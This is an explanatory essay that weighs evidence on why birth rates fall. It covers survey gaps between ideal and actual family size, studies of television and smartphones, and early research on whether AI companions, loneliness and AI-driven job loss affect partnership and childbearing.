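Goldin's model and the comparison model both predict a gap between the children people want and the children they have, and the gap seems large. According to Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children*, Americans in July 2025 said on average that the ideal family has 2.7 children, 1.1 more than the fertility rate. The average ideal has stayed between 2.4 and 2.8 since the early 1970s. Because the ideal has been stable while births have recently fallen, Mahler and colleagues conclude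 that costs or constraints have changed, rather than norms about family size.

But the gap of 1.1 children overstates how many more children people want. The fertility rate drops when women delay having children, even if they eventually have as many. Women born in the mid-1970s had an average of 2.21, only about half a child short of the ideal. Gallup also asks about families in general, rather than what respondents want for themselves. Only 2% of Americans called a childless family ideal, far fewer than the share who will have no children. Tom, who prefers travel and his band, could tell Gallup that two children are ideal for a family and still want none.

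Questions about people's own plans get different answers. Americans aged 20 to 39 planned to have an average of 2.3 children in 2012 but only 1.8 in 2023, according to *U.S. adults in their 20s and 30s plan to have fewer children* (Hays, 2025). Plans had been steady in the decade before 2012, according to a Catholic News Agency (2025) report on the same analysis. *Declining Birth Rates in the US* (Hotchkiss and Partey, 2026) compared generations of women at the same ages and found a sharp fall in the desire for children only in Generation Z, whose oldest members were born in the late 1990s.

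American births began their latest fall in 2007, when the oldest of Generation Z were about ten, so that generation's tastes can't have started it. Goldin notes that teenagers aged 15 to 19 account for 36.7% of the decline between 2007 and 2019, and a girl who doesn't have a baby at 17 may still want children. The early years of the decline therefore look mostly like delay, constraint and better options, and changed wishes probably matter more in the later ones.

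Surveys about people's reasons seem to contradict one another. Xinhua's *Young people willing to marry and have children if affordable* (2026) describes a United Nations survey of more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Two children was the most common ideal in most regions, and 72% rated economic and housing problems as important barriers. B.T.'s *Unge drømmer om en børneflok men noget spænder ben* (2026) reports that eight in ten of about 30,000 young people in Denmark want to be parents. But Cohen (2026), in *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, reanalyzed a Pew Research Center survey of childless Americans and found that most of their reasons were preferences, such as not wanting children or wanting other things more.

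Much of the conflict arises because the surveys asked different groups. The United Nations asked young adults in general, most of whom hope for a family and worry about paying for it. Cohen's figures come from people who had no children and, if young, didn't expect any. That group is growing. Deseret News (2024) reports that the share of American non-parents who don't expect ever to have children rose by 10 percentage points in five years, to 47%. It is also easy to call cost a barrier in a survey, and the answer doesn't show what a couple would give up to overcome it. Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults suggests people aren't simply choosing smaller families* (2026) reports that one in five adults in an earlier United Nations survey expected fewer children than they wanted. That is a lot of people, but most respondents did not report such a shortfall.

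A gap between how many children people want and how many they have is good evidence that something is stopping them, whether rent, a missing partner, infertility or competition over schooling. A fall in the number they want is harder to interpret, because people may have come to value children less or may have stopped wishing for what they didn't expect to get. American history gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Births peaked in 1957 and then fell, but the ideal family stayed at between 3.3 and 3.6 children until 1967 before dropping to 2.8 by 1973. If ideals are again following births down, cheaper housing might do a lot for people now in their teens and much less for those who have already settled on a life without children.

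## Have television and smartphones already lowered birth rates?

The companies behind television and smartphones weren't trying to change how many children people had. If these technologies changed birth rates anyway, they are the closest precedents for AI changing family life as a side effect. Such an effect is hard to establish because a popular technology reaches most people within a few years, while wages, laws and schooling are also changing. Researchers therefore look for places that got the technology earlier than others for reasons unrelated to births.

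### Small families on television

Brazil's fertility rate fell from about 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, while the television network Rede Globo was extending its signal across the country. Globo's most popular programmes were evening soap operas called novelas. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea looked at 115 novelas and found that 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or younger had no children and 21% had only one.

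They then used census data to compare areas before and after the signal arrived. In areas with Globo, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about half a percentage point lower, or roughly 5% below average. They associated one or two more years of schooling with a similar difference. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that viewers stopped having children earlier.

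The stories themselves seem to have mattered, not just access to television. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no such effect. In areas with Globo, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular baby names included that of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. The census data don't cover attitudes, so the study can't show whether women came to want fewer children or only became more willing to act on a wish they already had.

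For *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster surveyed women about their attitudes in 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during that time. After it arrived, the share of women who wanted their next child to be a boy fell by 12 percentage points, and women considered wife-beating acceptable in about 10% fewer situations. They also reported more say in household decisions, an increase as large as Jensen and Oster would have expected from more than five extra years of education. Births fell too, mainly because women waited longer between children, so a three-year study can't show whether they ended up with smaller families. Some women may have learned from television which answers sound modern, but that wouldn't explain the fall in births.

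The American evidence is more disputed. In June 2009 MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers. Kearney and Levine, in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015), compared changes in teenage births between areas where many people watched the show and areas where few did. Teenagers who were already worried about pregnancy might have been more likely to watch, so Kearney and Levine predicted each area's audience from how much MTV people there had watched before the show existed. They estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3% in the year and a half after it began, about a quarter of the total decline in that period. Internet searches and tweets suggested that it also increased interest in birth control and abortion.

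This method assumes that, without the show, teenage births would have followed parallel trends in areas that watched a lot of MTV and areas that watched little. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner tested this in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020). The estimated effect disappeared when they allowed for different trends in areas with different racial compositions or unemployment rates. They also found a similar "effect" years before the first episode when they extended the data further back. Kearney and Levine published a reply defending their estimate, but the earlier "effect" is a strong sign that something other than the show was responsible.

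### The iPhone experiment

Kearney and Levine have also named the iPhone as one possible source of the "shifting priorities" behind falling births. From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network, which covered all of South Dakota but none of Montana. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, used this monopoly as a natural experiment. They compared the 914 counties where AT&T's mobile internet reached more than 90% of people with the 1,399 counties where it reached fewer than 10%. They looked for effects from 2008 onwards, because almost every baby born in 2007 had already been conceived when the phone went on sale.

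Between 2007 and 2011, births to women aged 15 to 19 fell by 26.0% in counties with near-universal coverage and by 13.8% in counties with little or none. This simple comparison is misleading because the counties with near-universal coverage were much more urban. *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026) points out that births have been falling faster in cities, which would make the iPhone's effect look larger than it was.

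Myers and Hooper tried to correct for this in two ways. The first, entropy balancing, weights the control counties so that as a group they resemble the treated counties. For example, if the treated counties are 65% urban on average and there are two control counties, one 20% urban and the other 80%, giving the second three times the weight of the first makes the control group 65% urban too. They matched the groups on the share of people who were Black, Hispanic, urban or Republican voters. The second method, synthetic difference-in-differences, chooses weights that make births in the two groups follow parallel paths before 2008. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

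| Age of women | Fall in births, matching on county traits | Fall in births, matching on earlier births |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| 20–24 | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–29 | 1.0% (could be chance) | 1.3% |
| 30–34 | 2.7% | 3.6% |

To get a national figure, Myers and Hooper applied the estimates for each age group to every county in proportion to its AT&T coverage. The general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) fell by 6.2 between 2007 and 2011. They attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that fall, or 33% to 52%, to the iPhone.

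To check whether births would have fallen anyway in the places AT&T covered, Myers and Hooper looked at Verizon and Sprint, which had good networks but no iPhone, and no Android phones until late 2009. Neither network's coverage had a detectable effect on teenage births in 2008 and 2009. By 2011, after both carriers had started selling Android phones, teenage births in counties that had Sprint but not AT&T were about 8% lower than expected. The 2011 estimate for Verizon was also a decrease, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

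### A phone or a recession?

The demographer Jennifer Beam Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, argues that the comparison is nothing like an experiment because AT&T built its network where it expected to make money. The treated counties were 66.4% urban on average, compared with 28.2% for the controls, and their median household income was about $74,000, compared with $56,300. Few control counties resembled the treated ones, so entropy balancing weighted those few heavily. As a result, the 1,399 control counties carried only as much information as 77 equally weighted ones. Reason's *The Smartphone Theory of Birth Rate Decline Still Doesn't Hold Up* (2026) adds that rural places also differ in religion, norms and access to birth control, and that matching on a few traits may not correct for these differences.

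The Great Recession began in December 2007, six months after the iPhone went on sale. Dowd notes that the housing crash hit urban areas especially hard. If births there fell more for that reason, both of Myers and Hooper's methods could wrongly attribute the drop to the iPhone. They controlled for local unemployment, incomes and house prices in some versions, but Dowd doubts that this is enough, because the same downturn may have affected births differently in rich cities and poor rural counties. The Verizon and Sprint comparisons don't rule out the recession either, because they leave out counties with AT&T service and so mostly compare rural places with one another. Dowd suggests testing whether AT&T coverage also predicts things an iPhone couldn't cause, such as home foreclosures. If it does, the recession is probably responsible for the difference in births.

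In May 2011, near the end of the study period, only about 12% of women and 13% of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone. Myers and Hooper calculate that if people paired up at random, at least one partner would own an iPhone in about 27% of couples in areas with AT&T service. They estimate with their second method that births in this age group were 10.1% lower in 2011. If the whole drop came from couples with an iPhone, their births would have to fall by about 37%, since 0.27 × 0.37 is about 0.10. With the first method, the required fall is 14%. For teenagers, it is 40% to 56%.

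Myers and Hooper reply that the iPhone could also affect people who didn't own one. If a few people with iPhones stop organising parties, their friends without iPhones also lose a chance to meet someone. This is plausible for 2011 but harder to believe for 2008, when the second method already shows a sizeable drop in teenage births. Most babies born that year were conceived in 2007, when the phone cost $499 plus at least $59.99 a month and Apple had not yet opened its App Store. Dowd also finds it odd that births fell about as much among married women as among unmarried women, which fits a recession better than a phone that keeps people from meeting.

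The paper's estimates failed some of its own checks. Verizon coverage appeared to reduce births at ages 25 to 39 by roughly 3% to 5% before Verizon sold either iPhones or Android phones, and Sprint coverage appeared to reduce them at ages 20 to 24 by about 3%. When Myers and Hooper pretended that the iPhone had arrived in an earlier year, entropy balancing produced false effects. In five of six age groups, the largest false effect was bigger than the estimate for the iPhone's real first year.

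Myers and Hooper acknowledge these problems, prefer their second method and base their central claims on women aged 15 to 24. But the 33% to 52% figure rests partly on their estimate that the iPhone held back a rise in births among women over 30, the group for which their checks are least reassuring. Among women under 30, they attribute only 20% to 35% of the decline to the phone.

When Myers and Hooper dropped counties with T-Mobile service, the remaining 369 treated counties were much more rural, yet births at ages 15 to 24 were still roughly 4% lower than expected. This result is harder for the critics to explain. The difference between city and countryside may therefore account for much, but not all, of the original estimate.

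In July 2026 ProMarket published *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), which repeats Myers and Hooper's case without mentioning Dowd. It answers the objection about good coverage with the Verizon and Sprint comparison, saying their coverage "did nothing to births", which is true of teenagers but not of every age group. It dismisses the recession as the cause because births kept falling after it ended. The continued fall is a good reason to look for another cause of the long decline, but it doesn't show that the recession hit treated and control counties equally between 2008 and 2011. In late August the abstract of Myers and Hooper's paper on the National Bureau of Economic Research's website still gave the 33% to 52% figure. A modest effect on young women is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a figure that high.

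### How a gradual change could tip

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, explain how a gradual fall in the price of phones could suddenly change how teenagers spend time together. In their model, each teenager has a free afternoon and can either meet friends or talk to them by phone. Let m be the share of teenagers who choose the phone, and p its price, adjusted for quality. The two choices are worth:

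Meeting in person: α(1 − m) + θ

Using the phone: β + δm − p

Here α is the value of having friends around in person, and θ is how much a teenager likes going out. β is the value of the phone even if no friends use it, and δ is the value it gains as they join. Each choice therefore becomes more attractive as more people make it.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo illustrate the model with α = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 2. Suppose the price is 2 and a girl has an average liking for going out, θ = 0. If 40% of the others are on their phones, going out is worth 0.6 to her and the phone 0.3, so she goes out. If 60% are on their phones, going out is worth 0.4 and the phone 0.7, so she stays in. At 50%, both are worth 0.5.

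At this price there are three equilibria, where nobody wants to switch given what everyone else is doing: almost everyone is out, almost everyone is on the phone, or the group is split in half. The split doesn't last, because if a few more people choose either option, it becomes the better choice for others and the group moves towards it.

The price determines which equilibria exist. The table uses the same illustration, in which liking for going out follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with a scale of 0.3, centred here on zero:

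| Price of the phone | Share on the phone in a lasting equilibrium | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Almost 0% | None |
| 2 | About 1% or about 99% | 50% |
| 1.5 | About 6% or over 99% | About 19% |
| 1.4 | Over 99% | None |

If all teenagers start out meeting in person, about 94% still go out after the price falls from 3 to 1.5. But a further small cut to 1.4 makes enough of them switch that going out becomes worse for their friends, who switch too, until nearly everyone is on the phone.

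Now suppose the price rises again to 2. Almost everyone went out the last time the price was 2, but they don't go back, because someone who went out now would find hardly anyone there. In this example, the price would have to rise above about 2.54 before the phone equilibrium broke down. Economists call it hysteresis when reversing a cause doesn't reverse its effect. Taking away one teenager's phone achieves even less, since her friends are still on theirs. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo conclude that the whole group would have to change together.

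Nobody's tastes change in this model. An incentive, the price, changes and this changes the norms, much as Marta's high rent could influence Ines. The change isn't necessarily bad just because it is hard to reverse. With these numbers and a price of 2, the average teenager gets about 1.5 when everyone is on the phone and about 1 when everyone is out. Other values of α and δ could make everyone worse off.

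The idea that such a change may not reverse follows from the assumptions and has not yet been tested. The quality-adjusted price of smartphones fell by about 84% between 2007 and 2019, so there was no large price rise to study. The result also requires friends' choices to matter a lot compared with differences in taste. If the scale of tastes in this example were above 0.75 instead of 0.3, there would be only one equilibrium at each price, and raising the price again would reverse the effect of lowering it.

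Real teenagers didn't switch all at once, either. According to Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 68 minutes a day socialising in person in 2003 and 38 minutes in 2019. They place the tipping point in 2006 and 2007, because the share of teenagers with a mobile phone rose from 45% in late 2004 to 63% in autumn 2006. Most of those phones were not smartphones, which fits poorly with Myers and Hooper's finding that Verizon and Sprint coverage had no effect on teenage births until those networks had Android phones.

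### Evidence from hills and phone masts

Teenage birth rates began falling faster in many countries at about the same time. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report that across 19 high-income countries, the rate typically fell by 0.3% in 2007 and by 5.7% in 2010. Australia's rate also went from roughly flat to falling by about 7% a year, even though the country avoided the recession. Australia is the best evidence against the recession argument, but it shows only that a recession wasn't necessary for the decline. Phones were also not the only thing spreading between countries at the time.

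They also report that the break was confined to the young. Across 128 countries, births to teenagers fell faster than each country's overall birth rate after smartphones arrived, while births to women over 25 didn't. But women over 25 have most of the babies, so their births are bound to stay fairly close to the overall rate. The comparison therefore shows that teenagers were affected most, but can't rule out an effect on older women.

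Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used the ruggedness of land to isolate the effect of digital networks on teenage births in the United States. Rugged land makes it expensive to lay cable and put up phone masts, so rugged counties tend to have worse networks. If ruggedness affects the change in teenage births only through those networks, any link between ruggedness and that change must reflect the networks' effect. Across 3,084 counties, they estimated that 10 percentage points more 4G coverage made the fall in the teenage birth rate between 2003 and 2018 larger by 9.8 percentage points, and that the same increase in home broadband made it larger by 18.9 percentage points.

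Following each county over time gives much smaller estimates. Ten more percentage points of broadband predict only 0.83% fewer teenage births after four years, and ten more points of 4G only 0.07% fewer. At the broadband rate, the 55-point expansion of broadband would have reduced teenage births by 4.6%, but they fell by about 70%. Scaling up the terrain estimate in the same way gives a fall of about 65%, which would leave almost none of the decline to contraception or other causes. The small effect of 4G also disappears when Hudson and Moscoso Boedo allow cities and rural areas to follow different trends.

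They argue that the two methods measure different things, since long-term differences between places can include changes in friendships and habits that a four-year comparison misses. That may explain part of the gap, but rugged counties are also poorer, and the terrain-based 4G estimate shrinks by about 65% when Hudson and Moscoso Boedo control for income. They leave income out of their preferred version because good networks may raise incomes. But if these counties are poor for reasons that long predate 4G, the estimate wrongly includes some of the effects of wealth.

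The same method gives an estimate of 2.7 to 4.0 additional teenage suicides per 100,000 for each 10-point increase in 4G coverage, compared with an average of 13.9. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo take this as support for their theory, because isolation should reduce births and raise suicides. But at that rate, a 40-point difference in coverage would roughly double the teenage suicide rate. An effect that large suggests that ruggedness reflects other differences between counties.

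England and Wales offer a useful comparison because the National Health Service provides free contraception. Conceptions among girls under 18 in England fell by 1.3% a year before 2007 and by 8.9% a year afterwards, very close to the change in American teenage births. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo examined 294 local authorities, all in England despite the study's description. They found that a 10 percentage point increase in 4G coverage predicted about 5.7% fewer conceptions over four years. They had no local coverage figures from before 2017, so they assumed that coverage had risen in a straight line from zero in 2013. Two of the four yearly estimates link more coverage to more conceptions, though neither is distinguishable from zero. British 4G began only in late 2012, so it can't have caused the decline to speed up after 2007, although earlier phones might have.

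Hudson and Moscoso Boedo extend their theory to adults in a companion paper, *Wide and Shallow* (2026). They argue that phones make it easy to keep up many shallow connections, which leaves less time for the deep ones that lead to marriage and children. They calculate that if phones had stayed as expensive relative to other goods as they were in 2007, 43% of the fall in American fertility wouldn't have happened. The figure comes from a model they fitted to the trends it explains, so it is an estimate of how large the effect would be if the theory is right.

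### What might carry over to AI

The novelas probably worked through their stories. Smartphones had no message about family size, so if they reduced births, they probably did it by taking up time. ProMarket suggests that a phone only needs to be slightly more appealing than the boring, awkward hours in which people used to meet, and doesn't need to turn anyone against relationships. If that is right, an AI companion could lower births by filling people's evenings, without discouraging anyone from having a child. This could happen even if persuasion has little effect, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, where eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved people's views.

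The evidence that births fell because people spent less time together is still weak. According to Myers and Hooper, Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 minutes in 2024. But Dowd points out that time with friends was fairly flat during the years of the iPhone study. It is also unclear whether teenagers had less sex. A school survey shows a decline, but Myers and Hooper distrust it because so many schools stopped taking part. In the national survey they prefer, about a quarter of girls and women aged 15 to 19 had had sex in the past month, in 2002 and in the late 2010s. The share who used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. Phones may have contributed to this rise by making information easier to find, but that is a different mechanism from keeping people apart, and it would mean that teenagers had gained control over whether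 they became parents.

Many of the missing births were unintended, and the largest fall was among teenagers. Most people would count that as good news. It can't happen on the same scale again, because even if American teenagers had no babies at all, the fertility rate would fall only from 1.60 to about 1.54. For AI to reduce births much further, it would have to affect adults who might otherwise have planned a family, probably by making them less likely to form couples. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that the falling share of Americans aged 25 to 44 who are married accounts for about 70% of the decline since 2003 in the number of children per adult in that age group.

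## What is AI already doing to partnership and childbearing?

AI could discourage adults from starting a family by offering them company they prefer to a partner's, or by taking away the pay that families depend on. Researchers have run good experiments on chatbots and loneliness, but they have not yet measured the effect of AI companions on births in a whole population. The best evidence on pay comes from studies of how factory robots and foreign competition changed marriage before chatbots became common.

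### How many people have an AI companion?

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship or emotional support range from 4% to about half, mainly because surveys ask different people about different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of American adults ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. One in five adults under 30 use them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) uses a much broader definition of emotional or social use and puts the figure at 27% of American adults who use the internet.

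Romantic use of AI is the kind most likely to affect births. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Of these, 15% often chatted with a romantic AI companion and another 34% had at least tried it, though the paper's own summary puts the second group at 20% to 30%. The paper also cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of Americans aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

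The 10% and Pew's 4% could both be right. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of all American adults, so if 10% of them had an AI partner, that would add only 2 percentage points to the national figure. The 15% may be too high, because it comes from an online panel that isn't very representative of the country. For example, 15% of the sample described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above most national estimates. But *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) suggests that people understate their demand for romantic companions, which would make survey figures too low.

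Even people who use a companion app mostly don't treat it as a lover. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, asked users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, to describe their relationship with its chatbots. Among 331 people who were still using chatbots about a year after they first took part, 42% described a supportive companion and 3.6% a romantic or intimate partner. Some people also use general assistants for romance. The partnered young adults in *Secret Soulmates* most often chose ChatGPT for romantic chats, and counting downloads of companion apps would miss this use.

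Most young people who have an AI companion also have a strong in-person friendship. In an international Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% said they had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one such friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Even if everyone without a strong in-person friendship had an AI companion, more than three-quarters of those with a companion would still have such a friendship.

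### AI partners and human ones

Willoughby and colleagues found that 9% of their sample often both chatted and role-played with a romantic AI companion. After adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, they estimated that these frequent users had a 28% chance of being in a highly stable relationship, compared with 42% for everyone else. Their chance of communicating well with their partner was 74%, compared with 82%. But they were more likely to be highly satisfied with the relationship (57% compared with 49%). The difference in satisfaction came from satisfaction with physical intimacy, and frequent users reported slightly more sex with their human partner.

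The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether AI companions weaken relationships or people in weak relationships turn to AI companions. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge this, although they state in a summary heading that the companions reduce stability. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, which both work to strengthen marriage, sponsored the survey. That isn't a reason to dismiss the data, but the numbers deserve more weight than phrases such as "counterfeit love".

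One result does suggest a change in tastes. *Secret Soulmates* reports the share of users who wished that their human partner behaved more like their AI companion as 50% in one place and 60% in another. If people come to expect a partner who is always available and never annoyed, fewer real people will seem good enough. *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study of 29 people in romantic relationships with the chatbot Replika. One woman said that any future human partner should have a character like her Replika's. Others said they had married their chatbots, and a 36-year-old woman was pregnant in her current role play. The researchers recruited participants from online groups for Replika users, so the study shows how strong such attachments can get but not how common they are.

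Virtual romance can also go with more interest in marriage. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a survey of 503 Chinese adults who had had a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year, often in a romance game. Those who found the relationship emotionally fulfilling or authentic were less interested in marrying, and this link was stronger among men. But those who felt happy and competent with their virtual partner viewed marriage more favourably, and those who felt more immersed were more likely to endorse traditional marriage norms. The researchers had expected immersion to have the opposite effect. Perhaps the games, whose stories often follow conventional courtship, give shy players some practice. This survey also can't separate cause from effect, since people who already wanted to marry may have enjoyed the games differently.

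*Digital Desire*, a 2026 systematic review by Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi, covers 32 studies of relationships between people and AI, in which most participants were in their twenties and thirties. The studies report less motivation for human romance among some users and changes in sexual behaviour, but also comfort and support for socially anxious people. Grace and colleagues think these changes could plausibly lead people to form couples later and make conception less likely, but they write that confirming any effect on reproduction will take long-term studies, especially of whole populations. Their conclusion that the trend "can have direct implications for fertility rates" is therefore a hypothesis. The surveys and interviews they reviewed had between 8 and 1,131 participants, far too few to detect a change in a country's births.

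### Do chatbots take time away from people?

Experiments give better evidence about cause and effect, because researchers decide at random who uses a chatbot. The largest, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI system of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. It had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those assigned to talk to AI rated the conversations as pleasant, but they ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

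The effects may be small. The plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), aimed for a final sample of 8,000, enough to detect a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations. AI also may not have been the cause. The plan lists rumination as a possible cause, and people who wrote about their worries in a diary every day for a month might also have become sadder and gone out less. The trial had no diary group, so it can't rule this out, but it does show that a pleasant habit can leave people with less company.

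Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty of the assistants. Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. In-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 57th percentile.

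These people had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some of them said that without it they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. An AI assistant might therefore reduce human contact just by answering questions that people used to ask one another, even if they don't treat it as a companion. Two weeks after the experiment, the group that had given up AI for longer was still less lonely, although only 442 people answered that survey. Everyone also knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up may be inclined to say that doing so helped them.

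Other trials are less discouraging. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes one in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or keeping a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot improved its users' mood, but only students who texted another student became less lonely. They were also the most likely to keep up the routine afterwards. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to offer support in return when talking to a person.

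The most favourable results come from short conversations. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found the effect named in its title. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and that a week of daily conversations also helped. This is compatible with the French result, because someone can feel better after every chat and still see less of her friends over the month.

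AI companions may also be less compulsive than critics fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than daily chats with an AI companion. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no proof of true attachment or a distinct addiction. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may keep some people from feeling close to it. Researchers at the University of Freiburg and Heidelberg University found that people felt close to an AI chat partner especially when they didn't know it was AI.

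Studies over longer periods mostly find that chatbot use and isolation go together. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries in which lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did were lonelier later. Zhang and colleagues found that, after a year, Character.AI users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person. But 63% of the original 1,182 participants had dropped out by then, and the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced human company or filled an existing gap.

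### From fewer dinners to fewer births

The experiments support the claim that using AI can take some time away from other people, at least for a few weeks. The evidence that it reduces partnership or childbearing is weaker. Seeing friends less doesn't necessarily mean dating less, and none of these trials followed people long enough to see who found a partner. The evidence on existing couples comes from a survey that can't show cause and effect. The Chinese survey asked about intentions to marry, and the pregnancies that users report are role-played. Only the link from couples to births is well supported, by research on causes other than AI. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that falling marriage accounts for most of the recent American decline in children per adult.

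A rough calculation shows how large the missing effect would have to be. Let u be the share of people of childbearing age who have an AI partner, and d the fraction by which this reduces the number of children they have. Starting from a fertility rate of 1.6, the new rate is

1.6 × (1 − u × d)

| Share with an AI partner (u) | They have 10% fewer children | 25% fewer | 50% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
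| 10% | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| 30% | 1.55 | 1.48 | 1.36 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

At today's level of romantic chatbot use among young Americans, the effect would be small even if d were large. The formula assumes that people who lose a possible partner to a chatbot find someone else. If they don't, the effect could nearly double. For example, with u at 10% and d at 25%, the rate would fall to about 1.52 instead of 1.56.

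Nobody knows d. It would be close to zero if most users would have stayed single anyway, and it could be negative if virtual romance gave shy people confidence. In *Secret Soulmates*, married people were the most likely to chat often with a romantic AI companion, at 17% compared with 13% of those who were dating, so some users already have partners. Even a large effect might not show up in the birth figures yet. Someone who got an AI girlfriend at 17 in 2025 won't reach 30, a common age for a first child in rich countries, until 2038.

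### Jobs, pay and marriage

AI could also stop people from having children without changing what they want. Marta, who couldn't afford a second bedroom, would be worse off if she or her boyfriend lost their job to AI. Economists have traced how earlier technologies and trade affected births by changing people's incentives.

*When Work Disappears* (2019), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, studied American areas that lost manufacturing work to foreign competition between 1990 and 2014. When young men's earnings fell relative to young women's, fewer people married, fewer had children, and a larger share of mothers were unmarried. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (2024), by Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella, found more divorce and cohabitation in American areas with more industrial robots. Married couples there had fewer children, but births outside marriage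 rose, so overall fertility did not change. *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (2023), by Anna Matysiak, Daniela Bellani and Honorata Bogusz, found that robots tended to reduce fertility in heavily industrial and less educated regions, but may have increased it in better-educated, prosperous ones.

Restoring men's pay doesn't necessarily restore marriage. *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson, 2018) found that when fracking raised the wages of American men without degrees, births increased but marriages did not. By then, having children outside marriage had become much more acceptable. That norm shifted while men's jobs were disappearing and may have persisted after their pay recovered, much as the teenagers in Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model stay on their phones after the price goes back up.

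These studies are an uncertain guide to AI, because robots and imports mostly replaced factory workers, many of them men, while chatbots are best at office work, much of which women do. In Goldin's model, the better a woman's job pays, the more she risks losing if the father doesn't do his share. If AI cut the pay in the demanding job from $110,000 back to $90,000, the woman in the earlier example would have the child. In this model, AI could raise births by lowering women's pay, though few people would say that increased women's influence.

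Evidence on women who lose their jobs points the other way. In *Clash of Career and Family* (2012), Emilia Del Bono, Andrea Weber and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer compared Austrian women who lost their jobs with similar women who didn't. Losing a job reduced births by 5% to 10% over the following three to six years, mostly among white-collar women. The interrupted career seemed to matter more than the lost income, perhaps because women wanted to re-establish themselves before having a child. Goldin's model leaves out this period of rebuilding because it compares settled levels of pay. If AI kept changing which office skills were worth having, many women could spend their thirties rebuilding their careers and put off having children. Couples might also wait for fear of losing their jobs, even if they never did.

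### How AI could raise births

AI could reduce the time parents spend on a child as well as the money. In the example based on Mahler and colleagues' model, each child cost a couple $20,000 a year, half of which was the value of the working time they gave up. If an AI tutor and a better household robot halved that time, the cost would fall to $15,000 a year, unless the parents used the saving to do more for each child.

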